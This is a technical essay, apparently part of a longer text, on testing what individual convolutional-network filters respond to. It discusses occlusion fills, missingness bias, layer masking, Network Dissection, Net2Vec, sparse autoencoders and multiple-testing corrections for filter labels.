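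King and colleagues also compared activation maps before and after occlusion. When the photographs were occluded with black lines, 58% of the most active area in the final layer of a 101-layer ResNet had also been most active in the intact photograph, compared with 70% for lines in scene colours. This suggests that black disturbs the late layers more, although the figures come from only 18 photographs. Each map also combines many filters, weighted by their importance for the predicted class, so individual filters could behave differently.

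Choosing a better flat colour doesn't always help. On a photograph of a band-aid, Lindl and colleagues tried eight rules for choosing the colour, including black, the mean of the covered region and the mean of its neighbours. The band-aid did not come out as the most important region under any of them. They found that this kind of failure happens when the colour resembles what it replaces, or when the shape of the covered region reveals its content.

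They also used the Fréchet inception distance to measure how unfamiliar the filled images are. This measure takes the average responses of the 2,048 filters in the last layer of Inception-v3, fits one bell-shaped distribution to those for real images and another to those for filled images, and computes the distance between the two. The distance was 30.5 when they replaced random segments of each image with their mean colour. With generated content, it was 6.7 for LaMa, a recent program for filling holes in images, but 56.5 for DeepFill, an older one. A generated fill can therefore disturb the late filters more than a flat colour does.

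A low distance doesn't prove that the objects were removed well, because a program that redrew every covered object perfectly would score zero. The distance also pools thousands of images, so it can't show which filters changed or in which direction.

### The outline left by the mask

Suppose a filter responds to the outline of a dog's head. Covering the head with a grey patch of the same shape lowers the response from 10 to 8, while a square patch lowers it to 3. Someone who used only the head-shaped patch could wrongly conclude that the head hardly matters to the filter, because that patch hides the fur and eyes but leaves the outline visible.

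*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls a related problem class information leakage. It shows that a mask's shape alone can reveal enough about the class to distort the scores that researchers use to compare explanation methods.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested how much a classifier uses the shape of a mask. They took photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly and masked each object along its outline. Then they cut the mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner of the photograph. The rearranged mask has the same area and colour but no longer resembles the object. Moving the quarters also uncovers part of the object, which raises accuracy regardless of the mask's shape, so the useful comparison is between ways of masking.

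One study introduced layer masking, which keeps the covered region out of the network's calculations as far as possible, and compared it with black and grey fills. Averaged over the classes, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy when the mask had the object's shape and the highest when that shape was broken up, which indicates the least reliance on shape. Black and grey fills left accuracy much higher for sunglasses and obelisks, whose outlines are distinctive and whose real colours are often black or grey. A black fill also led to errors, as the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse.

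*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) chooses masks without regard to the image or its class, so the mask can't reveal anything about the class. A part probe can't ignore the image because its patch has to cover the part, but it can use a plain rectangle for every part. The rectangle will also hide some collar or lawn. If the head-shaped and rectangular patches give similar drops, neither the outline nor the extra area matters much. If the drops differ, covering the collar separately shows whether it accounts for the difference.

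### How masking distorts predictions

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term missingness bias for errors caused by how an experimenter marks a region as missing. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into squares 16 pixels wide and blacked out increasing numbers of squares. When a quarter of the squares were gone, ResNet-50's new predictions mostly had little to do with its original ones. When half had been removed at random, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

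Removing the least relevant squares first also changed the predictions quickly, so the loss of important content can't be the main cause. Jain and colleagues compared the CNN with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of separate squares and can skip some of them without filling them in. The transformer's predictions were much more stable, so the visible squares often held enough evidence for a correct answer, although another kind of network may use that evidence differently.

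Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated this kind of test on ResNet-50 with regions of several shapes, including irregular segments that follow the contours in the photograph. They removed the regions in random order. The figures below are the model's accuracy averaged from nothing masked to everything masked.

| Masking method | 16-pixel squares | Irregular segments |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.395 |
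| Grey | 0.240 | 0.463 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.551 |

Black and grey do far more damage as scattered squares than as irregular segments. With black squares, removing the most relevant ones first gave a higher average, 0.340, than removing them at random. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered black squares looking like a maze or a crossword, while the most relevant squares lie next to each other.

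A part probe covers a single connected region, and a head 50 pixels wide takes up only 5% of a standard image, so the distortion should be much smaller than in these experiments. Agarwal and Nguyen tested conditions closer to the probe's by sliding a patch 53 pixels wide across 1,000 photographs and looking only at positions outside the object. The probability of the class changed by 0.09 on average with a grey patch and by 0.04 with a generated one. Some of the 0.04 may be a real effect of the surroundings, but the extra 0.05 with the grey patch probably comes from the grey itself.

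Even a change in the occluder's colour can affect which regions look important. LIME scores each segment of an image by covering random combinations of segments and fitting a linear model to the results. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the highest-scoring segments for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The segments agreed little more than random selections would.

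All of these experiments measure class predictions, but a CNN computes its prediction from the responses of its last convolutional filters. So when black squares changed a prediction from flatworm to crossword puzzle, some of those responses must have changed. The experiments don't show which ones changed, or whether the squares affected them as much as the loss of a head would. If a prediction stays the same under occlusion, the responses may still have changed in ways that cancel out or don't affect the output of later layers.

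None of these studies occludes the same named parts with several fills and compares the response drops of individual filters. The experiment would take little compute, since the same runs can be used for every filter.

### Using several fills

For three parts and their background controls, using three fills instead of one raises the cost from seven runs per photograph to 19. Here are invented head scores, after subtracting the background drop for the same fill:

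| Filter | Grey | Noise | Generated background |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 58% | 61% |
| B | 60% | 8% | −5% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 55% |

Filter A is a good candidate for a head filter. Filter B probably reacts to something about the grey patch. Filter C may well depend on the head, and a grey patch might hide this because the dogs are grey. The averages of 21% for B and 33% for C would make both look like weaker versions of A, so it's better to report the range. Even agreement between fills isn't conclusive, because the patch's outline or straight edges can affect the filter in the same way with every fill.

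When the fills disagree, there may be no principled way to choose between them. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) found that the results of heatmap tests on medical images depended on the fill, and that there was no clear criterion for a reliable one, so it rejected such tests for its data. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) changed the fill from blur to a mean colour and got a different ranking of heatmap methods on the same 120 images. However, its uncertainty ranges were wide, and nearly all comparisons under the mean colour were consistent with no difference.

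Knowing what the images show can suggest a better fill. One of the medical fills replaces each pixel with its average value in scans of healthy patients. The images have to line up, so this wouldn't work for photographs of dogs, but it could work for pictures of a machine taken from a fixed camera. If some of those pictures show the machine without a particular part, their average could be used as the fill when that part is occluded.

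### Generated fills and redrawn parts

Filling the masked region with generated content avoids leaving an obvious patch, but it may restore the part that the mask was meant to remove. If a mask hides a dog's snout and leaves the rest of the face visible, the most plausible fill is another snout. The filter's response then hardly falls, and an experimenter who doesn't look at the filled image will conclude that the snout didn't matter.

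When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips in a photograph, the mask missed a few pixels at their borders, and LaMa used these remnants to reconstruct the fruit. When they widened the mask, LaMa drew background instead. In other examples, widening the mask by 8 pixels removed the object, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

Widening the covered region can also hide neighboring parts. For a head in a box 50 pixels wide, a margin of 8 pixels on every side increases the covered area by 74%, enough to cover the collar. In a test on 100 photographs, Lindl and colleagues' explanations scored best on average with a margin of 3 pixels, and a margin of 8 was worse than none. They chose the regions by automatic segmentation, so the best margin for hand-drawn boxes could differ.

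Generated fills are also better at hiding objects than at hiding backgrounds. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept a bird and had DeepFill fill in everything around it, the program added feathers and beaks to the surroundings. DeepFill is therefore poorly suited to Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, which hides everything except a small region. It is more promising for covering a head, although Agarwal and Nguyen found only a modest benefit when they used it with a sliding patch. The error in locating objects fell from 41.9% to 38.95%, which is about the same as the error from drawing a box around the entire photograph.

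The computing time is manageable for named parts. DeepFill takes about 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, so the six fills for three parts and three controls take just over a second. At the same speed, a sliding patch with 5,184 positions would take 17 minutes per photograph. The time a person spends checking whether the part has reappeared matters more than the computing time.

### Training with masked images

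Another remedy is to make the fill familiar by training the network on masked images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% on these. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for most of the original accuracy, and most of the ordinary network's drop came from its unfamiliarity with masked images.

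Masked training also helped in Jain and colleagues' experiments. They trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the squares blacked out, and masking then changed its predictions much less. LIME's explanations were clearly better than random ones for this network, but not for the ordinary one. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

Retraining creates a serious problem for interpreting filters because it produces a different network. If training starts from random weights, there is no reason to expect filter 40 of the new network to resemble filter 40 of the old one, so the labels can't be transferred. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the original explanations. They use retraining to compare methods for finding important pixels, where this matters less. Even for that purpose, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*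 (2023) reports a persistent bias in the scores related to blurriness. Continuing to train the existing network might keep its filters closer to the originals, but someone would have to check that for each filter.

Training with one fill also doesn't make a network robust to others. King and colleagues tested small ResNets on images partly covered by patches in colours taken from each image. Accuracy was 61.6% after training without patches, 62.3% after training with random black patches and 65.7% after training with random coloured ones. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained with grey patches handled grey patches well, but its predictions still depended on the mask's shape.

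Many published networks were trained on images with grey patches. How a network was trained is easy to look up, and it may be the best reason to prefer one flat colour over another.

### Masking inside the layers

Layer masking leaves the network's weights alone and changes how each layer handles the covered region. At every convolution or pooling step it does the following:

1. Set the covered values to zero.
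2. Starting from the edge, fill in a narrow band of the covered region with averages of the neighbouring values. The band is as wide as the filter.
3. Apply the filter as usual.
4. Mark an output position as covered only if its whole input window was covered, and pass this new mask to the next layer.

The band removes the sharp step that excited edge-sensitive filters in the dog photograph. With this method, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet when up to half of the squares were missing. The method needs no extra training, but it requires writing a masked version of each type of layer.

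Balasubramanian and Feizi designed their masking method for class predictions, and using it to probe filters would need some care. In an early layer, many positions lie wholly inside the covered head, and the method sets them to zero. If the head takes up 5% of the image, a filter with the same response everywhere would lose 5% of its sum, even though it does not respond specifically to heads. Dividing the sum by the uncovered share of the map corrects this, and the method makes the same correction before it computes the class scores.

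In the fifth layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network, a 50-pixel head can't fill the 139-pixel receptive fields. No position at that depth would count as covered, so every response would depend partly on values that the method filled in earlier. These values should be less disruptive than a black square, but nobody has shown that they are neutral for individual filters.

### Correcting the output

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the class scores without changing the image or the network. They use pairs of intact and masked inputs to learn a linear adjustment that brings the prediction for the masked input back towards the prediction for the intact one. This often reduced missingness bias at least as much as retraining did on medical images, text and tables. They conclude that the bias is often superficial. They tested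 images with a vision transformer, so the result may not apply to CNNs.

The linear adjustment can't correct the filter responses that a probe measures, because it acts after the filters have responded. Its success also doesn't show that masking left those responses unchanged. If a black patch raised the responses of a hundred filters in a regular way, the adjustment might restore the right class while all hundred responses stayed wrong.

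## Whether a filter stands for one part

Suppose an experimenter has settled the question of fill. Grey, noise and generated background all lower a filter's response by about 60% when they cover a dog's head, and an equal patch of lawn hardly lowers it at all. The obvious label is "head filter", but it makes three claims that the drop doesn't establish:

1. The filter responds to heads, and not just to something that heads have, such as fur.
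2. The filter responds to little else.
3. The network represents heads mainly with this filter, and not with many filters together.

A filter that responds to fur anywhere on the dog can produce the 60% drop when the head is covered. Suppose the filter's response is summarised by its maximum, and the photographer focused on the face, so the sharp fur there gives a 10 and the blurrier fur on the torso gives a 4. Covering the head lowers the maximum to 4, while covering the torso changes nothing, so the filter appears to detect heads. More photographs of dogs would probably repeat the mistake, because photographers usually focus on faces. A photograph of a fur rug would reveal it, because the filter would respond even though there is no head.

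### Sensitivity and selectivity

A filter is sensitive to a part if covering that part substantially changes the filter's response. It is selective for the part if little else affects its response. Occlusion measures sensitivity directly, but it tests selectivity only against whatever else is in the photograph.

Here are the responses of three invented filters to a head, a wheel and a patch of grass. If several of these are in view, a filter's responses to them add up.

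| Filter | Head | Wheel | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

All three are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In a photograph of a dog leaning out of a parked car, with no grass in view, Filter 2 has a response of 10. Covering the head lowers it to 0, and covering the wheel leaves it at 10. This gives the head the best possible part score, even though the filter responds just as strongly to grass. More photographs of dogs in car parks would give the same result, so testing selectivity requires photographs without heads.

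How common the part is also matters. Suppose 200 of 10,000 photographs contain a dog's head, and a filter is active in 90% of those and in 10% of the rest. It is then active in 180 photographs with a head and 980 without one. Covering the head might lower the response sharply in all 180, but only 16% of the photographs that activate the filter contain a head.

### How many parts have a filter

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured how well filters pick out parts across the photographs in PASCAL-Part, a dataset in which people have outlined the parts of objects. They fitted a box around each outline. After merging fine distinctions, such as left and right wheels, and dropping tiny or rare parts, they had 105 parts from 16 classes. Their main network was AlexNet, trained first to classify images and then to detect objects.

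They treated every local peak in a filter's feature map as a detection of the part. A detection was correct if the area shared by its box and the marked box was at least 0.4 of the total area covered by the two. They then computed each filter's average precision, as Zhou and colleagues had done for whole objects.

The filters had a lot of help. The test images were ones the network had trained on, cropped to the object, so a head filter that also responded to distant grass lost little. For each filter and part, a regression converted the filter's large square receptive field into a box of the right size and shape. Without this step, the best single filters in layer 5 averaged 6.1%, compared with 19.0% with it. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the most successful candidates, also searched for combinations of filters that worked well together. These are the average precisions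 over the 105 parts:

| Layer | Best single filter | Best combination found | All filters in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.6% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 14.4% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 19.1% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 17.8% | 21.1% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 24.2% | 9.2% |

The results vary widely between parts, which the averages don't show. For a person's head, one layer 5 filter reached 58.2% and the search found no combination that did better. For a cow's head, the best filter reached only 24.6%, and a combination of 34 filters reached 41.7%. Even combinations did badly on horses' ears (6.6%) and people's feet (2.6%).

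Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as emerging in the network if the best combination in layer 5 exceeded 30%, and 34 of the 105 parts did. The count rose to 71 when they ignored false alarms and required only that a combination find more than half of a part's instances. So for at least 37 parts, the filters responded to the part in most photographs but also in too many other places. Covering those parts in an occlusion test might well give large drops, even though the part's name would be a poor label for the filters.

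Large parts emerged most, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's average precision and its size relative to the object. Some of this may come from the scoring, because the same position error reduces the overlap more for a small box. A box 20 pixels wide that is 10 pixels off to one side has an overlap of 0.33 and fails, while a box 100 pixels wide with the same error has an overlap of 0.82. But the wheels of bicycles and motorbikes and the heads of people still scored around 60%, though they take up only about a fifth of the object.

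These parts also matter a lot for recognising the object. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out each part and recorded the fall in the class score, which correlated with average precision at 0.65. This supports their view that networks learn the parts that help them recognise objects. However, the fall correlated even more strongly with size, at 0.87, so it's hard to say how much of the 0.65 is due to usefulness rather than size.

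Scores also depended on the network's training. With combinations of last-layer filters, AlexNet scored 24.2% after training on object detection, 23.2% after image classification alone and 18.1% after training on scenes. The deeper VGG16 scored 26.1% with detection training and 22.1% without it. A search for head filters is therefore less likely to succeed in a scene classifier, even with careful occlusion.

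### What people saw in the strongest responses

A filter might match a part that PASCAL-Part doesn't include, such as a car's door handle. The second half of the study therefore relied on the annotators, who judged each layer 5 filter by the ten photographs of a class that activated it most strongly. A filter counted as responding to a concept if its active areas covered that concept in at least seven of the ten. On average, 7% of the 256 filters responded to a semantic part of a given class, 3% to background and 10% to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. About 78% matched nothing the annotators could identify.

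By this test, 59 of the 105 parts had a filter, as did 29 parts outside the list, including bicycle spokes and car grilles. The count is higher than 34 because a filter only has to follow the part in the ten photographs that activate it most strongly. Its responses to the other photographs of the class can't disqualify it.

Part filters are much more common among the filters that influence a class's score than among filters in general. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set each filter's feature map to zero and found that, on average, only nine filters clearly changed the score of a given class. About 40% of these responded to semantic parts, compared with 7% of all filters, so someone who examines only influential filters could easily overestimate how many filters in the layer stand for parts.

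Several filters detected the same part in different classes, such as the wheels of cars and bicycles. This supports the label "wheel", as it did for Li and colleagues' filter 410. Another filter responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may respond to a more general pattern that people don't recognise. The pattern could be contact with the ground, for example, which all three parts share. If the filter responds as strongly to a photograph of a wheel hanging on a wall as to wheels on cars, it can't be detecting contact with the ground.

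### Matching filters to labelled regions

To label a filter without covering anything, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compare its strongest activity with regions that people have already labelled. They built the BRODEN collection for this purpose. The method works as follows:

1. Run the network on every image and find the threshold $T_k$ that filter $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
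2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and mark the area $M_k(x)$ where it reaches the threshold.
3. Compare this area with the labelled area $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$, using

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

4. Give the filter the label with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

Because the sums run over many images, the score counts responses in places without the concept. It therefore tests selectivity far more broadly than occluding photographs of dogs does. A filter that responds to dog heads and grass would have a large marked area outside the heads, which would lower its score for "head". But since the method keeps only the top label, the final list would omit the filter's response to grass if "head" scored higher. Bau and colleagues show one GoogLeNet filter that responds to both white ellipsoids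 and jets.

The fixed 0.5% also makes the score depend on how common a concept is. Suppose a filter marks 0.5% of the area counted. If dog tails occupy 0.01% of that area, the filter can't score above 0.02 for "tail", even if it marks every tail completely. If sky occupies 20%, the filter can't score above 0.025 for "sky", even if it marks nothing but sky. Neither score is high enough for the filter to get a label.

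Bau and colleagues tested automatic labels for filters in an AlexNet trained on scenes, using only filters whose meaning people had already agreed on. For the fifth layer, raters judged 71% of the automatic labels to be descriptive, compared with 91% of the labels written by people. For the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because BRODEN has few words for simple patterns. Sometimes the two kinds of label describe the same activity differently. People named one filter "windows", while the automatic method matched it to a chequered texture. Covering a window would also remove the chequered pattern, so occlusion alone wouldn't settle the disagreement. Testing the filter on a chequered tablecloth would be more useful, because the cloth has the pattern without the window.

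### Where the two methods disagree

Network Dissection records where the filter is active, and occlusion tests what the activity depends on. The methods can therefore give different labels to the same filter, as in these invented cases:

| Filter and test | Network Dissection | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the head, but its strongest response lies over the neck | Neck | Head |
| Depends on the collar, but its strongest response lies over the head | Head | Collar |
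| Responds to heads and more often to grass; occlusion uses photographs of dogs indoors | Grass | Head |
| Responds to heads; the photograph shows two equal heads, and the response is the maximum | Head | No drop |

Occlusion gives the better account of the neck and collar filters. Such cases are plausible because Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that a filter's response to a part can be off-centre, which is one reason they needed the regression. Neither label is adequate for the grass filter, although Network Dissection at least used images with grass. The last row shows the same problem as the face with two eyes. Running both methods takes little work compared with marking new photographs, and a filter deserves a closer look before anyone names it if their labels differ.

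### Whether single filters are the right thing to label

A layer with 256 filters produces 256 numbers at each position of an image. An experimenter could replace these with 256 weighted sums of them without losing any information. If the sums were as easy to label as the original filters, there would be little reason to think that a filter's label described anything special about that filter.

Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the outputs of AlexNet's fifth layer. The rotation mixes the outputs, but a second rotation can undo it exactly, so the later layers could still compute the same answers. After the rotation, the number of different concepts that matched at least one of the 256 outputs fell by 80%. Single filters in this network therefore match nameable concepts much more often than random mixtures of them do. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via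 Network Dissection* also concludes that filters are significantly more interpretable than expected from an arbitrary choice of axes.

How well filters align with concepts depends on training. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales each filter's responses during training, reduced the number of concepts matched by filters, although accuracy rose slightly. Bau and colleagues suspect that rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the representation.

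Random mixtures are a weak competitor, however. A mixture chosen for a particular concept may do much better than any single filter. In the example of the dog in the car, no filter is selective for heads, but the combination

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_1 + a_2 - a_3)$$

is. It gives 10 for a head, 0 for a wheel and 0 for grass. In the photograph, $h$ falls from 10 to 0 with the head covered and stays at 10 with the wheel covered. Filter 3 doesn't respond to heads at all, so a screening for head filters would discard it, but the combination needs it to cancel the responses to wheels and grass.

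### Learning a combination for each concept

In 2018, Fong and Vedaldi, in *Net2Vec*, learned such combinations for the concepts in BRODEN. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. To predict which pixels belong to a concept, they used the same 0.5% thresholds as Network Dissection and computed

$$M(x;w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big),$$

where the bracket equals 1 wherever filter $k$ exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, $w_k$ is a learned weight, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. They compared the result with the best single filter for the same concept. In a separate test, they predicted whether the concept was anywhere in the image, using each filter's average response. Both comparisons used images set aside from training.

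| Layer | Concepts for which the combination located the concept at least as well | Concepts for which it detected the concept at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

A single layer 5 filter seems sufficient for about a quarter of the concepts, but this is poor evidence that each of those concepts has its own filter. Fong and Vedaldi found that these concepts usually had few training examples or were very small, which made it difficult to learn a good combination of filters. The detection test results fit this explanation, since 103 of the 133 failures in layer 5 had at most 20 positive examples.

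The number of filters a concept needs depends on the task and the kind of concept. For locating a concept, performance peaked with the 8 most heavily weighted filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For detecting whether a concept was present, most kinds of concept needed about 50 filters, though performance on scenes was nearly at its best with 15. An experimenter who stops after finding one filter for heads is likely to miss several others that carry information about heads.

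Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often each filter was the best one for a concept, and some filters were the best for many. Some sharing was unavoidable because they tried to locate 682 concepts and the last layer has only 256 filters, so the count is less informative than the examples. Filter 66 in layer 5 was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. "Torso of a grazing animal" would be a reasonable single label, and it would be a stretch to call the filter polysemantic.

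The best filter for a concept often had no overlap with it. In many photographs of dogs, for example, the best dog filter did not exceed its threshold anywhere on the dog. Fong and Vedaldi therefore chose example images from every tenth of the range of non-zero scores, not only the top. The combination of filters marked most of the dogs and aeroplanes sensibly even near the bottom of the range, while the single filter's marks were readable only near the top.

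A learned combination shows that the filters contain enough information to find a dog's head, but the later layers may not combine them in that way. The combination also has an advantage over a single filter because it has many weights to fit to the labels, while a single filter has only one. Screening filters one at a time still finds many of the right ones, since for 82% of the concepts in layer 5, filters that did well alone also tended to get larger positive weights.

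Combining filters does not guarantee a clean separation between concepts either. Fong and Vedaldi compared the weights for different concepts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The weights for locating wheels and bicycles had a similarity of 0.86. If a bicycle combination stops responding when a wheel is covered, that could be because its weights are so similar to those for wheels.

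To probe a combination by occlusion, the experimenter computes its value before and after covering the part, as for a filter. The probe should use different photographs from those used to learn the weights, because a combination overfitted to the training dogs could otherwise look like one that responds to heads.

### Giving a filter several labels

Another way to handle a polysemantic filter is to stop forcing it to have one name. Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, give each filter a probability distribution over attributes. They worked with photographs of 200 bird species and extracted 9,649 phrases, such as "orange beak", from captions written by people. For attribute $t$ and filter $k$, the distribution is in effect

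$$p(t \mid k) \;\propto\; p(t)\sum_{x\,:\,t\in x} r_k(x),$$

where $r_k(x)$ is the filter's normalised average response to photograph $x$, and the sum includes every photograph whose captions mention the attribute. The factor $p(t)$ gives more weight to distinctive phrases than to common ones such as "small bird".

A filter might then have a high probability for both "blue head" and "black head". To explain a photograph, Guo and colleagues use other filters to decide between the two. If a second filter responds to blue heads but not to black ones, and it does not respond to this photograph, "black head" is the better explanation.

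The distribution describes the filter more faithfully than a single label, but it's built from whole photographs. When a photograph activates the filter, every attribute in the captions gets the same credit, so if the bird is blue all over, "blue wing" gets as much as "blue head". Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on other photographs to correct it, which works only if some birds have a blue head without blue wings. Covering the head would separate the two attributes in a single photograph. To score attributes of the head, the experimenter could replace $r_k(x)$ with the drop in response when the head is covered, and do the same with the wing for attributes of the wing.

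They tested the distributions by using them to combine the filters into a map for an attribute, then checking whether the map's highest point lay near the right place on the bird. The distance was within a tenth of the bird's size in 12.2% of cases, compared with 8.5% when every attribute used the same combination and 3.1% for random guesses. With a margin of three-tenths, the figures were 60.9%, 47.5% and 28.3%. So the distributions carry information about specific attributes, but much of the success comes from filters that respond to the bird in general.

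### Training filters to represent one part

Even if ordinary filters mix several parts, one can train a network so that each filter stands for only one. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) add a training objective for each filter in the highest convolutional layers, which requires no part labels. For an $n \times n$ feature map, they define $n^2$ templates, each peaking at one position and falling off around it, plus one that is negative everywhere. The objective rewards a filter when its maps fit a peaked template on images of one class and the negative template on all other images.

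On photographs of six kinds of animal, each filter's score was the share of images in which it overlapped its most frequent part. The average score rose from 0.348 to 0.654 for AlexNet and from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16. The filters' positions relative to the animals' heads, necks and torsos also became more stable.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.66% to 95.39% when separating one kind of animal from everything else, but rose from 89.71% to 91.60% when telling the six kinds apart. Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks because their skip connections, which add one layer's output to a later layer's, tend to mix the patterns of different filters in a single map.

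These part scores may overstate how much the filters themselves changed. During each run, the network multiplies the feature map by the template centred on its strongest response, which removes activity far from the peak. Zhang and colleagues computed the scores after this step, so a filter that responded with 10 to a cat's head and 6 to its leg would appear to respond only to the head. Occlusion is a good check, because covering the head moves the strongest response to the leg. The template moves with it and no longer removes the filter's response to the leg.

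The objective also rules out filters that are useful across classes. A filter that responds to the wheels of both cars and bicycles has a clear label but breaks the rule of one class per filter. Zhang and colleagues list filters for shared parts as future work. Because the method requires retraining, it can't explain the filters of an existing network.

### Concept scores for every filter

*ConceptFlow* (2025), like the bird study, scores every filter on each concept in a list. It first makes a "learning image", a picture of the pattern that the filter has learned, and overlays it on a photograph. The network extracts features from the combined image, and an attention module compares them with the listed concepts. The concepts with the highest attention scores become the filter's likely labels.

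The experiments used two small networks. One classified digits as odd or even, with 21 concepts ranging from strokes to whole digits. The other classified animals as carnivores or herbivores, with 49 concepts ranging from colours to animal names. In the early layers, attention was spread over many simple concepts, while in the last layer attention for a picture of a 7 was concentrated on "has digit 7".

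The attention module always divides a total of 1 among the listed concepts, even when a filter responds to something missing from the list, so a concentrated score doesn't prove selectivity. The score also comes from running the whole network on an altered image, so it doesn't directly measure the filter's own response.

*ConceptFlow* then looks for pairs of filters in neighbouring layers whose concept scores rise and fall together, and removes the connections between them. In the digit network, accuracy barely changed at first, which the paper attributes to backup connections carrying similar information. After nearly 30% of the connections had been removed, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Removing almost 95% of the other connections left accuracy at around 60%. The connections between paired filters clearly matter to the network, but this doesn't confirm the filters'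 labels, since their scores could rise and fall together whatever the labels were.

### Sparse features

Net2Vec needs labels to learn a combination. A sparse autoencoder finds combinations without them. It is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's responses from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. If $a$ is the list of filter responses at one position, the autoencoder computes features $z$ and minimises

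$$\Big\lVert a - \sum_j z_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0,$$

where $d_j$ is the pattern of filter responses that belongs to feature $j$. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the responses, and the second penalises activity. To keep the patterns from simply growing while the features shrink, training also limits the length of each $d_j$.

For the three filters in the first table of this section, a head produces the pattern (10, 10, 0), a wheel (10, 0, 10) and grass (0, 10, 10). If most positions contain only one of the three, the autoencoder would reach its lowest loss by learning a separate feature for each, which would separate the parts that the filters had mixed. The experimenter can then cover the head and measure the drop in $z_j$ instead of in a filter's response.

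There are good reasons to expect sparse autoencoder features to be more selective than filters, but sparsity doesn't guarantee it. If the layer produces nearly the same pattern for a car's wheel and a cow's leg, one feature can reconstruct both, and the training objective doesn't favor separating them. The autoencoder can also divide a part too finely, with one feature for poodle heads and another for terrier heads. Each feature would be highly selective, but covering the head of a random dog would usually leave any given one unchanged.

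Naming a sparse feature after the place where it is active can also go wrong, as with the "Despair" feature described earlier. But that example comes from a vision transformer and doesn't compare how selective sparse features and CNN filters are.

A direct comparison could use the part boxes in PASCAL-Part to score the best filter, the best learned combination and the best sparse feature on the same photographs. The best of 8,000 sparse features is more likely to match "horse's ear" by luck than the best of 256 filters, so the experimenter should choose the best of each kind on one set of photographs and score them on another.

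## Testing a filter's label on new interventions

The label "head filter" predicts that the filter's response will fall when a patch covers the head in a new photograph, and probably that it will rise when someone pastes a head into a picture without one. The photographs that suggested the label can't fairly test this prediction. When someone picks the best of many filters, its results on those photographs are partly due to chance, and that part won't carry over to new ones.

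### How many labels chance produces

Scoring 512 filters for five parts of a dog takes 2,560 tests. Suppose the cut-off for each test lets a filter unconnected to the part pass 5% of the time. If no filter in the layer responded to any of the parts, the filters would still pass about 128 tests. If the five tests for each filter were independent, 23% of the filters ($1 - 0.95^5$), or about 116, would get at least one label.

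The 128 is only an average. Every filter receives the same photographs, so if several control patches happen to land on plain sky, hundreds of scores can rise together.

One answer is a stricter cut-off. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) gives 0.002%, which keeps the chance of even one false label in the whole layer below 5%. It also throws out many real head filters. Testing the survivors on held-out photographs, which played no part in the screening, usually loses fewer. Suppose that 100 of the 2,560 pairs of filter and part are real, and that a real pair passes any one test 80% of the time:

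| | Real pairs that pass | Other pairs that pass | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 80 | 123 | 39% |
| Both sets | 64 | 6 | 91% |

The second set also gives a fairer estimate of the response drop, because luck inflated the passing filters' scores on the first set.

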